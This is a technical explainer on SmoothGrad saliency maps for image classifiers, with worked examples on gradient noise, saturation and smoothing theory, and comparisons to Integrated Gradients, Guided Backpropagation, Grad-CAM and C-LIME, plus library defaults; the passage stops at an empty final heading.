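# Smoothed gradient saliency maps: how SmoothGrad explains image classifiers, and its limits

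## Image classifiers and the gradient as a map of important pixels

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number for its importance to an image classifier's output. Displayed in greyscale or as a heatmap, it shows roughly which parts of a photograph led a neural network to label it "gazelle". SmoothGrad is a method for making these maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *SmoothGrad* as a fix for the simplest kind of saliency map, the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the pixels.

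### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on saliency maps uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of web photographs with 1,000 object categories and 1,281,167 training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

A colour photograph enters the network as a block of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A 224 × 224 image, a common size, has 150,528 numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, each output is a weighted sum over a small patch of the previous layer. The same weights apply at every position, so weights that detect a vertical edge can detect it anywhere in the picture. Many networks also have pooling layers, which shrink the array, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Training sets the weights, and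 a saliency map describes the network after training, when the weights no longer change.

The network applies a simple non-linear function after each weighted sum, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0). It leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. With ReLUs, the network's output is linear in the pixels as long as no ReLU switches on or off, and the output's slope changes abruptly when one does.

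The final layer produces one class score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, scores of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

Saliency maps normally start from the class score rather than the probability. Raising the cat score from 5 to 6 lifts the cat probability to 97.6%, but lowering the dog and fox scores by one point each has the same effect, so a map of the probability mixes evidence for the cat with evidence against the other classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for using scores when they generated artificial images to represent a class. They also tried probabilities, which produced worse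 images. In addition, the slope of a probability approaches zero as the probability approaches 100%, so the map fades when the prediction is most confident.

### The backward pass and the plain gradient map

The input gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel value, or how fast the score changes as that pixel value changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes all these derivatives in a single pass from the output back to the input. Estimating them by nudging the pixel values one at a time would mean rerunning the network for each of the 150,528 values.

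Using the chain rule, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the derivative of the score with respect to a pixel as a sum over every path that connects the two. Each path adds the product of the weights and the ReLU slopes along it. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input was positive and 0 if its input was negative, so a path adds nothing if any ReLU along it had a negative input.

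A network with two pixels and three ReLUs is small enough to do by hand. Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and let

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 1.5
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 1.5
- h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = 0
- S = 3h₁ − 2h₂ + 5h₃ = 1.5

The backward pass begins with the weights 3, −2 and 5 that link the hidden units to the score. Because h₃ is off, its weight of 5 adds nothing to the pixel gradients. The gradient is 3·2 + (−2)·1 = 4 for pixel x₁ and 3·(−1) + (−2)·1 = −5 for pixel x₂. As a check, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.01 raises S from 1.5 to 1.54.

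The plain gradient map, which papers often call the "vanilla" gradient, is this set of derivatives laid out in the shape of the image. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value. They justified using the gradient by analogy with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image (the first-order Taylor expansion), and that function's weights are the input gradient.

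The resulting map carries information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues took the 5% of pixels with the highest values as examples of object colour and the lowest 30% as examples of background. They used a segmentation algorithm to divide the image based on these examples, then drew a box around the largest piece. This procedure had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with five guesses per image. The winning entry had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on location labels, while the network used by Simonyan and colleagues was trained only on class labels.

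### Two meanings of "important"

A pixel can be important because a tiny change in it would move the score a lot (sensitivity), or because of what it adds to the current score compared with some picture in which it is missing (contribution). The input gradient measures sensitivity, but people very often read it as contribution.

Sensitivity and contribution differ even in a linear score y = w·x. The score's sensitivity to pixel i is the weight wᵢ, whatever the pixel's value, while the pixel's contribution, compared with a value of zero, is wᵢxᵢ. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investment example. Suppose that capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and that someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add $1.05 to the final capital if put into the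 first investment and $10 if put into the second. But the first investment supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second only $10,000. The second therefore ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

Saturation makes the gap worse. For example, the score S = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. Here x could represent the amount of striped texture in a photograph of a tiger, with the score no longer rising once there are enough stripes. At x = 1.5 the gradient is 0, so a plain gradient map would leave x dark, even though setting x to 0 would lower S from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to argue against plain gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

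Deleting one input at a time only partly solves the problem. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider what is in effect the function S = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with both inputs at 1. The gradient is zero for both inputs. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both drops it to 0, so how much each input contributes depends on whether the other is already missing.

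Ancona and colleagues argue that people usually want an explanation to show contribution, while sensitivity suits other jobs, such as finding the smallest change that would fool a classifier. That seems right, and it matters for SmoothGrad because its basic form averages gradients and so still measures sensitivity.

### Four other methods

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear score but fails for the saturated score, because 1.5 × 0 is 0. The product also tends to look crisper than the gradient alone, but Smilkov and colleagues note that some of this crispness may come from the photograph itself. The product is always 0 for pixels with the value 0,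 so if black is 0, the map of a black ball on a white background will never show the ball.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, handles saturation by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, often plain black, to the actual image x. Each pixel's value is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average of its derivative along the line. For S = min(x, 1) with baseline 0 and x = 1.5, the derivative is 1 on the first two thirds of the line and 0 on the rest. The average is therefore 2/3, and x receives 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, the full score. In general, the values add up to the difference between the score at the image and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per image.

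The attributions Integrated Gradients produces depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly and a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂. On photographs, according to *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), reasonable baselines such as black, white, blur or random noise can lead to maps that emphasise entirely different regions. The original arguments that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties also do not hold as first stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note published counterexamples and supply four new sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

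Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) block the signal at a ReLU if the ReLU was off, as usual, and also if the signal arriving from above is negative. In the small network above, this rule blocks the −2 at h₂, so the pixels receive 6 and −3 instead of the true gradient of 4 and −5. The resulting maps are sharp, but they no longer show the derivative of anything the network computes, and they lose much of the evidence against a class. They also vary surprisingly little with the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical for a photograph of both animals.

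Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in that paper, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps, the small grids of values that a late convolutional layer outputs. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight, takes the weighted sum of the maps, and sets negative values to zero. For the networks in the paper, the result is a 14 × 14 heatmap, which is then stretched over the image. Grad-CAM separates the cat from the dog well. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps of one ImageNet network to draw boxes around objects, the top guess was wrong 56.5% of the time with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with plain gradients. But each cell of the heatmap corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels, which is too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears mattered.

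### The speckle

A plain gradient map has a value for every pixel, so in principle it could show fine detail, but in practice it looks speckled. In the map that Smilkov and colleagues print for a photograph of a gazelle, bright dots cluster around the animal, but many also appear elsewhere. They call the match with regions a person would pick out "rough at best". The complaint has persisted as networks have improved. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes gradient-based maps as often dominated by noise, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists noise as a typical fault of raw saliency maps. Multiplying the gradient by the input or integrating gradients from a baseline does not remove the noise either. On Inception V3, a large ImageNet classifier, Ancona and colleagues saw pixel-scale noise in all the gradient-based methods they compared.

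One reading is that the speckle is accurate because the network really does use pixels scattered across the picture, in combinations that mean nothing to a person. A tidier map would then be less accurate. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) takes roughly this view, arguing that noise in the input gradient reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information, meaning fine detail that changes over very short distances.

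The other reading is that the gradient is a poor measure of importance. Saturation is one reason to think so. Another is that differentiation exaggerates small, rapid ripples. For example, 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking the gradient amplifies high-frequency features. Other proposals attribute the noise to particular parts of the network. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, suggested that irrelevant features leak through ReLUs, and *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* cites work that traces the noise mainly to max-pooling and to convolutions that skip positions.

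These readings are compatible, since a network's score could have real fine-grained ripples that the gradient exaggerates. Inspecting the map more closely will not show how much of the noise is real and how much is exaggeration. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues conceded that they could not tell in advance whether the noise was real, but they suspected that much of it came from meaningless local jumps in the derivative. They proposed averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

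## Computing a SmoothGrad map

Let M(x) be the plain gradient map of one class score at the image x. The SmoothGrad map is the average of M over n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Each ε is a noise image of the same shape as x. Its entries are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Every copy gets a fresh noise image. In pseudocode:

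```
c     = class with the highest score on the clean image
sigma = noise_level × (largest pixel value − smallest pixel value)
total = array of zeros, same shape as the image

repeat n times:
    noise = Gaussian array, mean 0, standard deviation sigma
    total = total + gradient of score c at (image + noise)

map = total / n
display map
```

The class has to stay the same for every noisy copy. Noise can change which class scores highest, so a program that picks the top class again for each copy may average gradients for "gazelle" with gradients for "impala". MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, picks the class again for each copy if the user doesn't specify one. The walk-through in keras_explainable's *Smooth-Grad* chooses the class once, from the clean image, and uses it for all 20 noisy copies. It also removes the final softmax, so the gradients are of the class score rather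 than the probability.

The program keeps the gradients' signs when it averages them, so a pixel whose derivative is +3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half ends up at 0. Sarpong and Commey point out that this signed average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, whereas an average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed network. If the display needs absolute values, the program can take them after averaging.

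A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad takes n of each, so a map made from 50 noisy copies of the image requires about 50 times as much computation. The copies do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can work on many of them at once. If they do not all fit in memory, the program can process them in smaller groups and keep only a running total of the gradients.

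### A two-pixel example

Suppose a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂) has the score S = 2·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂. The first pixel affects the score only above 0.5, where the ReLU switches on. At (0.48, 0.3), the ReLU is off, so the score is 0.3 and the plain gradient is (0, 1). The plain map therefore leaves the first pixel dark, even though raising it by just over 0.02 would make it affect the score twice as strongly as the second pixel does.

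Here is SmoothGrad with four noisy copies:

| Noise on x₁ | Noisy x₁ | Derivative for x₁ | Derivative for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 0.58 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.05 | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
| +0.03 | 0.51 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.12 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| **Mean** | | **1** | **1** |

The second pixel also gets noise, but its derivative is 1 everywhere, so the noise makes no difference. The SmoothGrad map is (1, 1).

As the number of copies grows, the average for the first pixel approaches 2 times the probability that the noise exceeds 0.02. For σ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, so Gaussian noise exceeds it with probability 0.42 and the exact average is about 0.84. An average over four copies can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, and 1 is the closest to 0.84.

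If x₁ rises from 0.48 to 0.52, the plain derivative jumps from 0 to 2, while the exact SmoothGrad value rises only from 0.84 to 1.16. The smoothed map is much less sensitive to which side of the switch the image is on. But the slope of S with respect to x₁ is always either 0 or 2, so 0.84 is an average of slopes over a neighbourhood of the image. That average depends on the size of the neighbourhood, which σ sets. With σ = 0.01, the value at 0.48 would be about 0.05, and the first pixel would be almost dark again.

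### The 2017 experiments

Smilkov and colleagues presented SmoothGrad in 2017 at a workshop on visualisation for deep learning at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their argument for averaging starts with a single pixel. They drew one noise image with a standard deviation of 0.01 and moved in a straight line from a photograph to the same photograph plus the noise. A person cannot tell the two ends apart, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. Yet the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply. They plotted these derivatives as fractions of the largest entry in the gradient to check that the changes were large compared with the rest of the map.

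The brightness of that pixel in a plain gradient map therefore depends on which of many indistinguishable images the network received, which is a good reason to distrust the value at any one point. But this is only one pixel in one image, along one random direction, so it shows that such swings happen but not how common they are. The line is also very short compared with the distances SmoothGrad averages over. Smilkov and colleagues got their best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, which a person can easily see. Rapid swings over invisible distances justify some averaging, but aren't enough by themselves to justify averaging over distances that large.

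Smilkov and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and on a small convolutional network for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, taken from a TensorFlow tutorial. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knows the true importance of each pixel.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" first compares methods on visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. The paper reports that SmoothGrad was consistently more coherent than both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in a random sample of 200 images. Guided Backpropagation produced the sharpest maps but was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most.

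Smilkov and colleagues could not explain why uniform backgrounds made such a difference. They suggested that the smoothness of the class score might depend on the image's texture, or that noise might affect some textures differently from others. The second possibility raises a doubt about the method, because part of the improvement could then come from the network's reaction to noise rather than from cancelling out meaningless swings in the gradient.

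Visual coherence is also a weak test of whether a map is correct. If a network recognises gazelles by the grass around them, an accurate map would highlight the grass, and a viewer looking for visual coherence would rate it poorly. The 200 images are decent evidence that SmoothGrad makes maps easier to read, but they provide little evidence about faithfulness, which is how well the maps reflect what the network uses.

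The other test was for discriminativity. If a photograph contains a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon. For several photographs with at least two recognisable objects, Smilkov and colleagues made a map for each of two classes, rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted the second from the first. They coloured positive differences red, negative ones blue and values near zero grey. A method that separates the classes well makes one object red and the other blue, while one whose maps don't depend on the class gives grey everywhere.

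SmoothGrad separated the objects best in these examples, and Guided Backpropagation seemed to separate them worst. Selvaraju and colleagues had likewise found that Guided Backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". This separation test is harder to pass with a merely attractive map, because a map that outlines every object would fail. But Smilkov and colleagues again judged the maps by eye and did not score how often each method succeeded.

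"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" describes the link between noisy maps and rapidly changing gradients as a "conjecture" with some empirical support, and calls for further evidence and theory that might confirm or refute it. It also proposes measuring coherence against existing datasets in which people have outlined the objects, finding systematic measures of discriminativity, and trying the method on other network architectures.

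### Smoothing other kinds of map

M in the formula can be a map other than the plain gradient map. Smilkov and colleagues also averaged Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation maps over noisy copies of the image, which made both look more coherent.

Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per map, so combining it with SmoothGrad over 50 noisy copies takes 1,000 to 15,000. The values for each copy sum to that copy's score minus the baseline score, so the averaged values sum to the average score of the noisy copies minus the baseline score. This can differ from the sum without smoothing, which is the original image's score minus the baseline score.

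Smoothing cannot restore the negative signals that Guided Backpropagation discards during the backward pass. The smoothed maps may look better, but averaging is no reason to expect them to distinguish a cat from a dog any better.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* applies SmoothGrad's averaging to maps that show which pixels of a training image influenced the network's output on a test image. It adds noise only to the training image. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting models, lists several variants of SmoothGrad, including NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of its input, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean.

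### Adding noise during training

Smilkov and colleagues also tried adding noise to the training images, which was already a standard way to prevent overfitting. In *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed that training with noise amounts to adding a penalty on the network's first derivatives.

A simplified calculation shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose the network has one output y, the correct value is t, and training minimises the squared error (y − t)². If the network is roughly linear near the image, with gradient g, then noise ε shifts the output by g·ε. The shift averages out to zero, but its square does not, and the expected error becomes

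(y − t)² + σ²‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives. For the network with three ReLUs in the previous section, the gradient was (4, −5), so noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.01 × (16 + 25) = 0.41 to the expected error. Training can reduce this extra error by finding weights that give smaller derivatives.

The experiment compared maps made with and without SmoothGrad, from networks trained with and without added noise. For both the MNIST and Inception networks, training with noise made the maps cleaner even without SmoothGrad, and combining the two gave the most coherent maps. Smilkov and colleagues did not report how the added noise affected either network's accuracy.

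SmoothGrad can explain a decision that an existing network has already made. Training with noise produces a different network, which may reach its decisions differently, so its cleaner map doesn't explain the original network's decision. Training with noise makes sense when someone can still choose how to train the network and wants its maps to be readable.

Later work supports the idea that training shapes the map, but suggests that training with random noise is not the most effective way to improve it. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, compared training with random noise to adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to increase its error as much as possible. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily recognised classes, random noise gave cleaner plain gradient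 maps than standard training, but adversarial training gave much better ones. After adversarial training, SmoothGrad and similar methods made only a minor difference because the plain maps were already clean.

Training a network to produce more readable maps can make it much less accurate. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports that adversarial training cut accuracy on ImageNette from 96.3% to 70.8%. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps cut it further, to 66.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training cut accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%, and accuracy with the blurring layer added was 80.8%. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from the networks with the blurring layer as more sufficient and trustworthy.

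A related technique, randomised smoothing, smooths the classifier itself with Gaussian noise to make its predictions harder to disturb. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) found recognisable structure in the gradients of such networks. Changing an image step by step in the direction that raises a class score made it look like that class. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) shows similar alignment in the gradients of robust networks trained with randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, but puts "excessively robust" networks in a separate group, so more smoothing is probably not always better.

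### Software

Most users will not need to write the loop themselves. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* describes a general library for PyTorch networks that includes SmoothGrad. PAIR's *Saliency Library*, from a Google research group, works with any machine-learning framework. MONAI has a PyTorch version for medical images. Xplique, keras_explainable and tf-keras-vis support TensorFlow and Keras, and innsight supports R. In tf-keras-vis' *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*, one function makes a plain gradient map, or a SmoothGrad map if the number of noisy samples is set above zero.

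Some libraries do not compute the 2017 formula by default. PAIR's library has a "magnitude" option, on by default, that squares each gradient before averaging. In the two-pixel example, the 2017 formula gives both pixels a value of 1, but averaging the squares gives 2 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. MONAI also squares the gradients by default, then takes the square root of their sum and divides by n, which gives 0.71 and 0.5. With either default, a map labelled "SmoothGrad" would show the first pixel as more important.

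In Captum, a wrapper called NoiseTunnel adds the noise and averages the output of whichever saliency method the user gives it. Captum's plain gradient method returns absolute values unless the user turns this off, so the signed average needs an explicit setting:

```
smooth = NoiseTunnel(Saliency(model))
grads = smooth.attribute(image, nt_type="smoothgrad",
                         nt_samples=50, stdevs=0.1,
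                         target=c, abs=False)
```

`stdevs` sets σ directly, so 0.1 means 10% noise only if the pixel values span a range of 1. Captum's default of 1.0 would add enough noise to obscure such an image.

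## Why averaging over noise cleans up the map

SmoothGrad computes each pixel's value by averaging that pixel's own derivative over many noisy copies of the image. Blurring a finished map instead mixes each pixel's derivative with those of its neighbours, all computed from the same image.

Averaging over noise can remove speckle and still leave a single important pixel sharp, whereas blurring the map spreads that pixel into its neighbours. Suppose the score is linear and five pixels in a row have the weights 0, 0, 3, 0, 0. The gradient of a linear score is the same at every image, so every noisy copy gives 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, and so does the average, at any noise level. A mild blur that takes half of each pixel's own value and a quarter of each neighbour's gives 0, 0.75, 1.5, 0.75, 0. Maps from real networks do lose detail when the noise is strong, because the noise changes the gradients themselves,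 for instance by hiding a fine texture that the network responds to.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared blurring with SmoothGrad on maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. One test puts images of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the map for a class falls in the right cell. Blurred maps did significantly better than SmoothGrad, except for gradient times input on one network, ResNet-18. In another test, where the score for a class can depend on only one cell, blurring lowered the results somewhat because it spread importance into neighboring cells. A grid cell is much larger than a pixel, so a map can do well in the grid test without getting individual pixels right.

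### A low ripple with a steep slope

Let t be the value of one pixel, between 0 and 1, and let the score be

f(t) = t + 0.01·sin(500t)

The sine term never moves the score by more than 0.01, so f is almost a straight line with slope 1. But the derivative of f is 1 + 5·cos(500t), which oscillates between −4 and 6 with a period of about 0.0126.

In a patch of clear sky where every pixel adds its own f(t) to the class score, two neighbouring pixels might have the values 0.5027 and 0.5089, which differ by less than two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The derivative is 6 for one and −4 for the other. A plain gradient map of the sky would be covered in speckle, even though the sky is nearly uniform and all its pixels affect the score in almost the same way.

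Averaging a cosine over Gaussian noise gives a cosine of the same frequency but a smaller height. For cos(kt), the height shrinks by a factor of exp(−k²σ²/2). Here k = 500, so:

- With σ = 0.01, the factor is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, and the averaged slope is 1 almost exactly, wherever t is.
- With σ = 0.001, the factor is 0.88, and the averaged slope still swings between −3.4 and 5.4.

Noise with σ = 0.01 spreads the copies over several cycles of the ripple, so the steep upward and downward slopes cancel, but noise with σ = 0.001 leaves most copies on the same part of the ripple as the original. The slopes also cancel only if they keep their signs. At σ = 0.01, averaging the absolute slopes would give about 3.2, and averaging the squared slopes would give 13.5.

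These are exact averages over infinitely many copies. With σ = 0.01, the slope at a single noisy copy has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so an average of 50 copies has a standard error of 3.5/√50, about 0.5. Most of the sky pixels would have values between 0.5 and 1.5, which is much better than −4 to 6 but still visibly uneven. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take about 5,000 copies.

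### The smoothed function

The average score over all possible noisy copies is itself a function of the image:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

E stands for the average over the noise. This is the smoothed function. Moving x slightly moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the derivative of the average score is the average of the derivatives:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

When the signs of the gradients are kept, SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side from n noisy copies of the image. The average and the derivative can be swapped for a ReLU network because its score has kinks but no jumps, and a noisy copy has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink. A SmoothGrad map therefore estimates the exact gradient of a different function from the one the network computes. For the ripple with σ = 0.01, that function is t + 0.00000004·sin(500t), which is practically the straight line t.

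Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) turn this identity into a general theory in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*. They separate the kernel, which determines how much weight the average gives to images at each distance, from the distribution that supplies the random noise. If the two differ, each gradient must be weighted by the kernel divided by the probability density of the noise. In SmoothGrad both are the same Gaussian, so every weight is 1. For any n, the expected value of the weighted average equals the gradient smoothed by the kernel. The average converges to that smoothed gradient as n grows, at a speed that depends on the noise distribution. NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the pixels, fits the same scheme.

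Zhou and colleagues also try kernels other than the Gaussian, including a flat one that weights all points within a fixed distance equally. For the ripple, a flat kernel with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves about 8% of the oscillation, so the slope still ranges from 0.6 to 1.4. The Gaussian does better here because its weights fade gradually instead of cutting off sharply in the middle of a cycle.

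### Stein's lemma and a link to linear regression

The gradient of the smoothed function has another form that contains no derivatives of the network. If p is the density of the noise and u = x + ε is the noisy image, then

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(u)·p(u − x) du

Only p depends on x here. Differentiating a Gaussian density p(u − x) with respect to x gives p(u − x)·(u − x)/σ², and u − x is the noise ε, so

∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)·ε]/σ²

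This is a version of Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables. To see why it gives a slope, suppose a single pixel's noise could only be +σ or −σ, with equal probability. The formula would then become [f(x + σ) − f(x − σ)]/(2σ), the slope of a straight line between two points on the curve. The Gaussian version combines such slopes for pairs of points at all distances from x.

The formula also limits the effect of fast ripples. If a ripple never moves the score by more than a, it can change any pixel's smoothed derivative by at most about 0.8·a/σ, no matter how fast it oscillates. With a = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.08. Without smoothing, the same small ripple could change the derivative by any amount if it oscillated fast enough.

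*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) uses Stein's lemma to connect SmoothGrad to C-LIME, a variant of LIME that the paper defines. LIME, from 2016, explains a prediction by making altered copies of the input, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple model to the results. C-LIME makes the copies by adding Gaussian noise to the input, then fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. The linear model's weights are the explanation, and unlike SmoothGrad, C-LIME computes them without differentiating the network.

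Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected output if they use the same noise. In a regression with one input, the slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. If the noise in each pixel is independent, this rule applies to each pixel separately, so C-LIME's weight for pixel i is cov(εᵢ, f(x + ε))/σ². Since εᵢ has mean zero, the covariance is E[f(x + ε)·εᵢ], and dividing by σ² gives Stein's formula. Because the expected outputs are equal, a robustness theorem for SmoothGrad also holds for C-LIME.

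The plain gradient is the slope of the score at one point, while SmoothGrad estimates the slope of the linear function that best fits the score over the noisy neighbourhood around that point. On the ripple at σ = 0.01, the best-fitting line has slope 1.

Even the best linear fit can describe the score poorly. If the score is |x| and the image is at x = 0, the slope is −1 on one side and +1 on the other. The average slope is 0, even though changing x in either direction raises the score. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* makes the general point that, with symmetric noise, the signed average misses any part of the score that changes the same way in both directions. The paper gives this as one reason to square the gradients before averaging.

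To check the equality, Agarwal and colleagues trained small networks on three datasets with between 2 and 15 inputs. The SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations moved closer together as the number of noisy copies grew, and they roughly agreed at about 100. C-LIME needs far more copies for photographs. Its linear model of a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so least squares needs more than 150,528 noisy copies to give a unique answer, whereas SmoothGrad gets all the derivatives for each copy from one backward pass. In the paper's bounds, the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME.

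### What happens to saturated pixels

The score S = min(x, 1) depends on x, but it is saturated at x = 1.5, so its plain gradient there is 0. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy falls below 1, where the slope is 1, if its noise is more than one standard deviation below the mean. This happens with probability 0.16, so the averaged slope is 0.16 and the pixel becomes faintly visible.

Averaging also helps when two inputs share the credit, as in S = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1). The plain gradient is zero for both inputs, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives each about 0.08.

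Averaging only partly fixes the problem. With σ = 0.1, the noise would have to be five standard deviations below its mean to bring x from 1.5 down to 1, so the averaged slope is practically zero again. Even with σ = 0.5, the result is an average slope of 0.16, which doesn't measure the full contribution of 1 that Integrated Gradients gives.

SmoothGrad helps even less when saturation depends on many pixels together. Suppose x is the average brightness of 100 pixels. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each pixel moves the average by only about 0.05, because most of the noise cancels. Moving the average from 1.5 to 1 would take a change ten times that size, so none of the 100 pixels would show up in the map. This kind of saturation seems likely in photographs, where an object covers thousands of pixels, so SmoothGrad is not a substitute for a method designed to handle saturation.

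The saturated score also helps to settle a disagreement about what SmoothGrad does. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) expands the average as a series. For one variable, it starts

f′(x) + (σ²/2)·f‴(x) + …

On this basis the paper argues that SmoothGrad "does not make gradient of score function smooth" but adds higher-order derivatives to the plain gradient. For the ripple, the series of derivatives is just another way of writing the smoothing. At σ = 0.01, the series multiplies the oscillation in the slope by 1 − 12.5 + 78.1 − …. Later terms reach about 30,000 in size, but the total is exp(−12.5), so stopping after a few terms would give a very wrong answer.

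The series fails for ReLU networks. Their scores are piecewise linear, so the higher derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks. At x = 1.5, every derivative of min(x, 1) is zero and the series gives 0, but the true average gradient is 0.16. The difference comes from noisy copies on the other side of the kink, which the derivatives at x = 1.5 don't capture.

*SmoothHess* (2023) addresses the same property of ReLU networks to measure interactions, meaning how much one input's effect depends on another. Interactions are normally measured with second derivatives, but averaging a ReLU network's second derivatives over noisy copies gives zero. *SmoothHess* instead applies Stein's lemma a second time to get the smoothed function's second derivatives from ordinary gradients. For min(x, 1) at x = 1.5 with σ = 0.5, the result is about −0.48, which is negative because the smoothed slope falls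 as x moves further into the flat region.

### Which variations the average keeps

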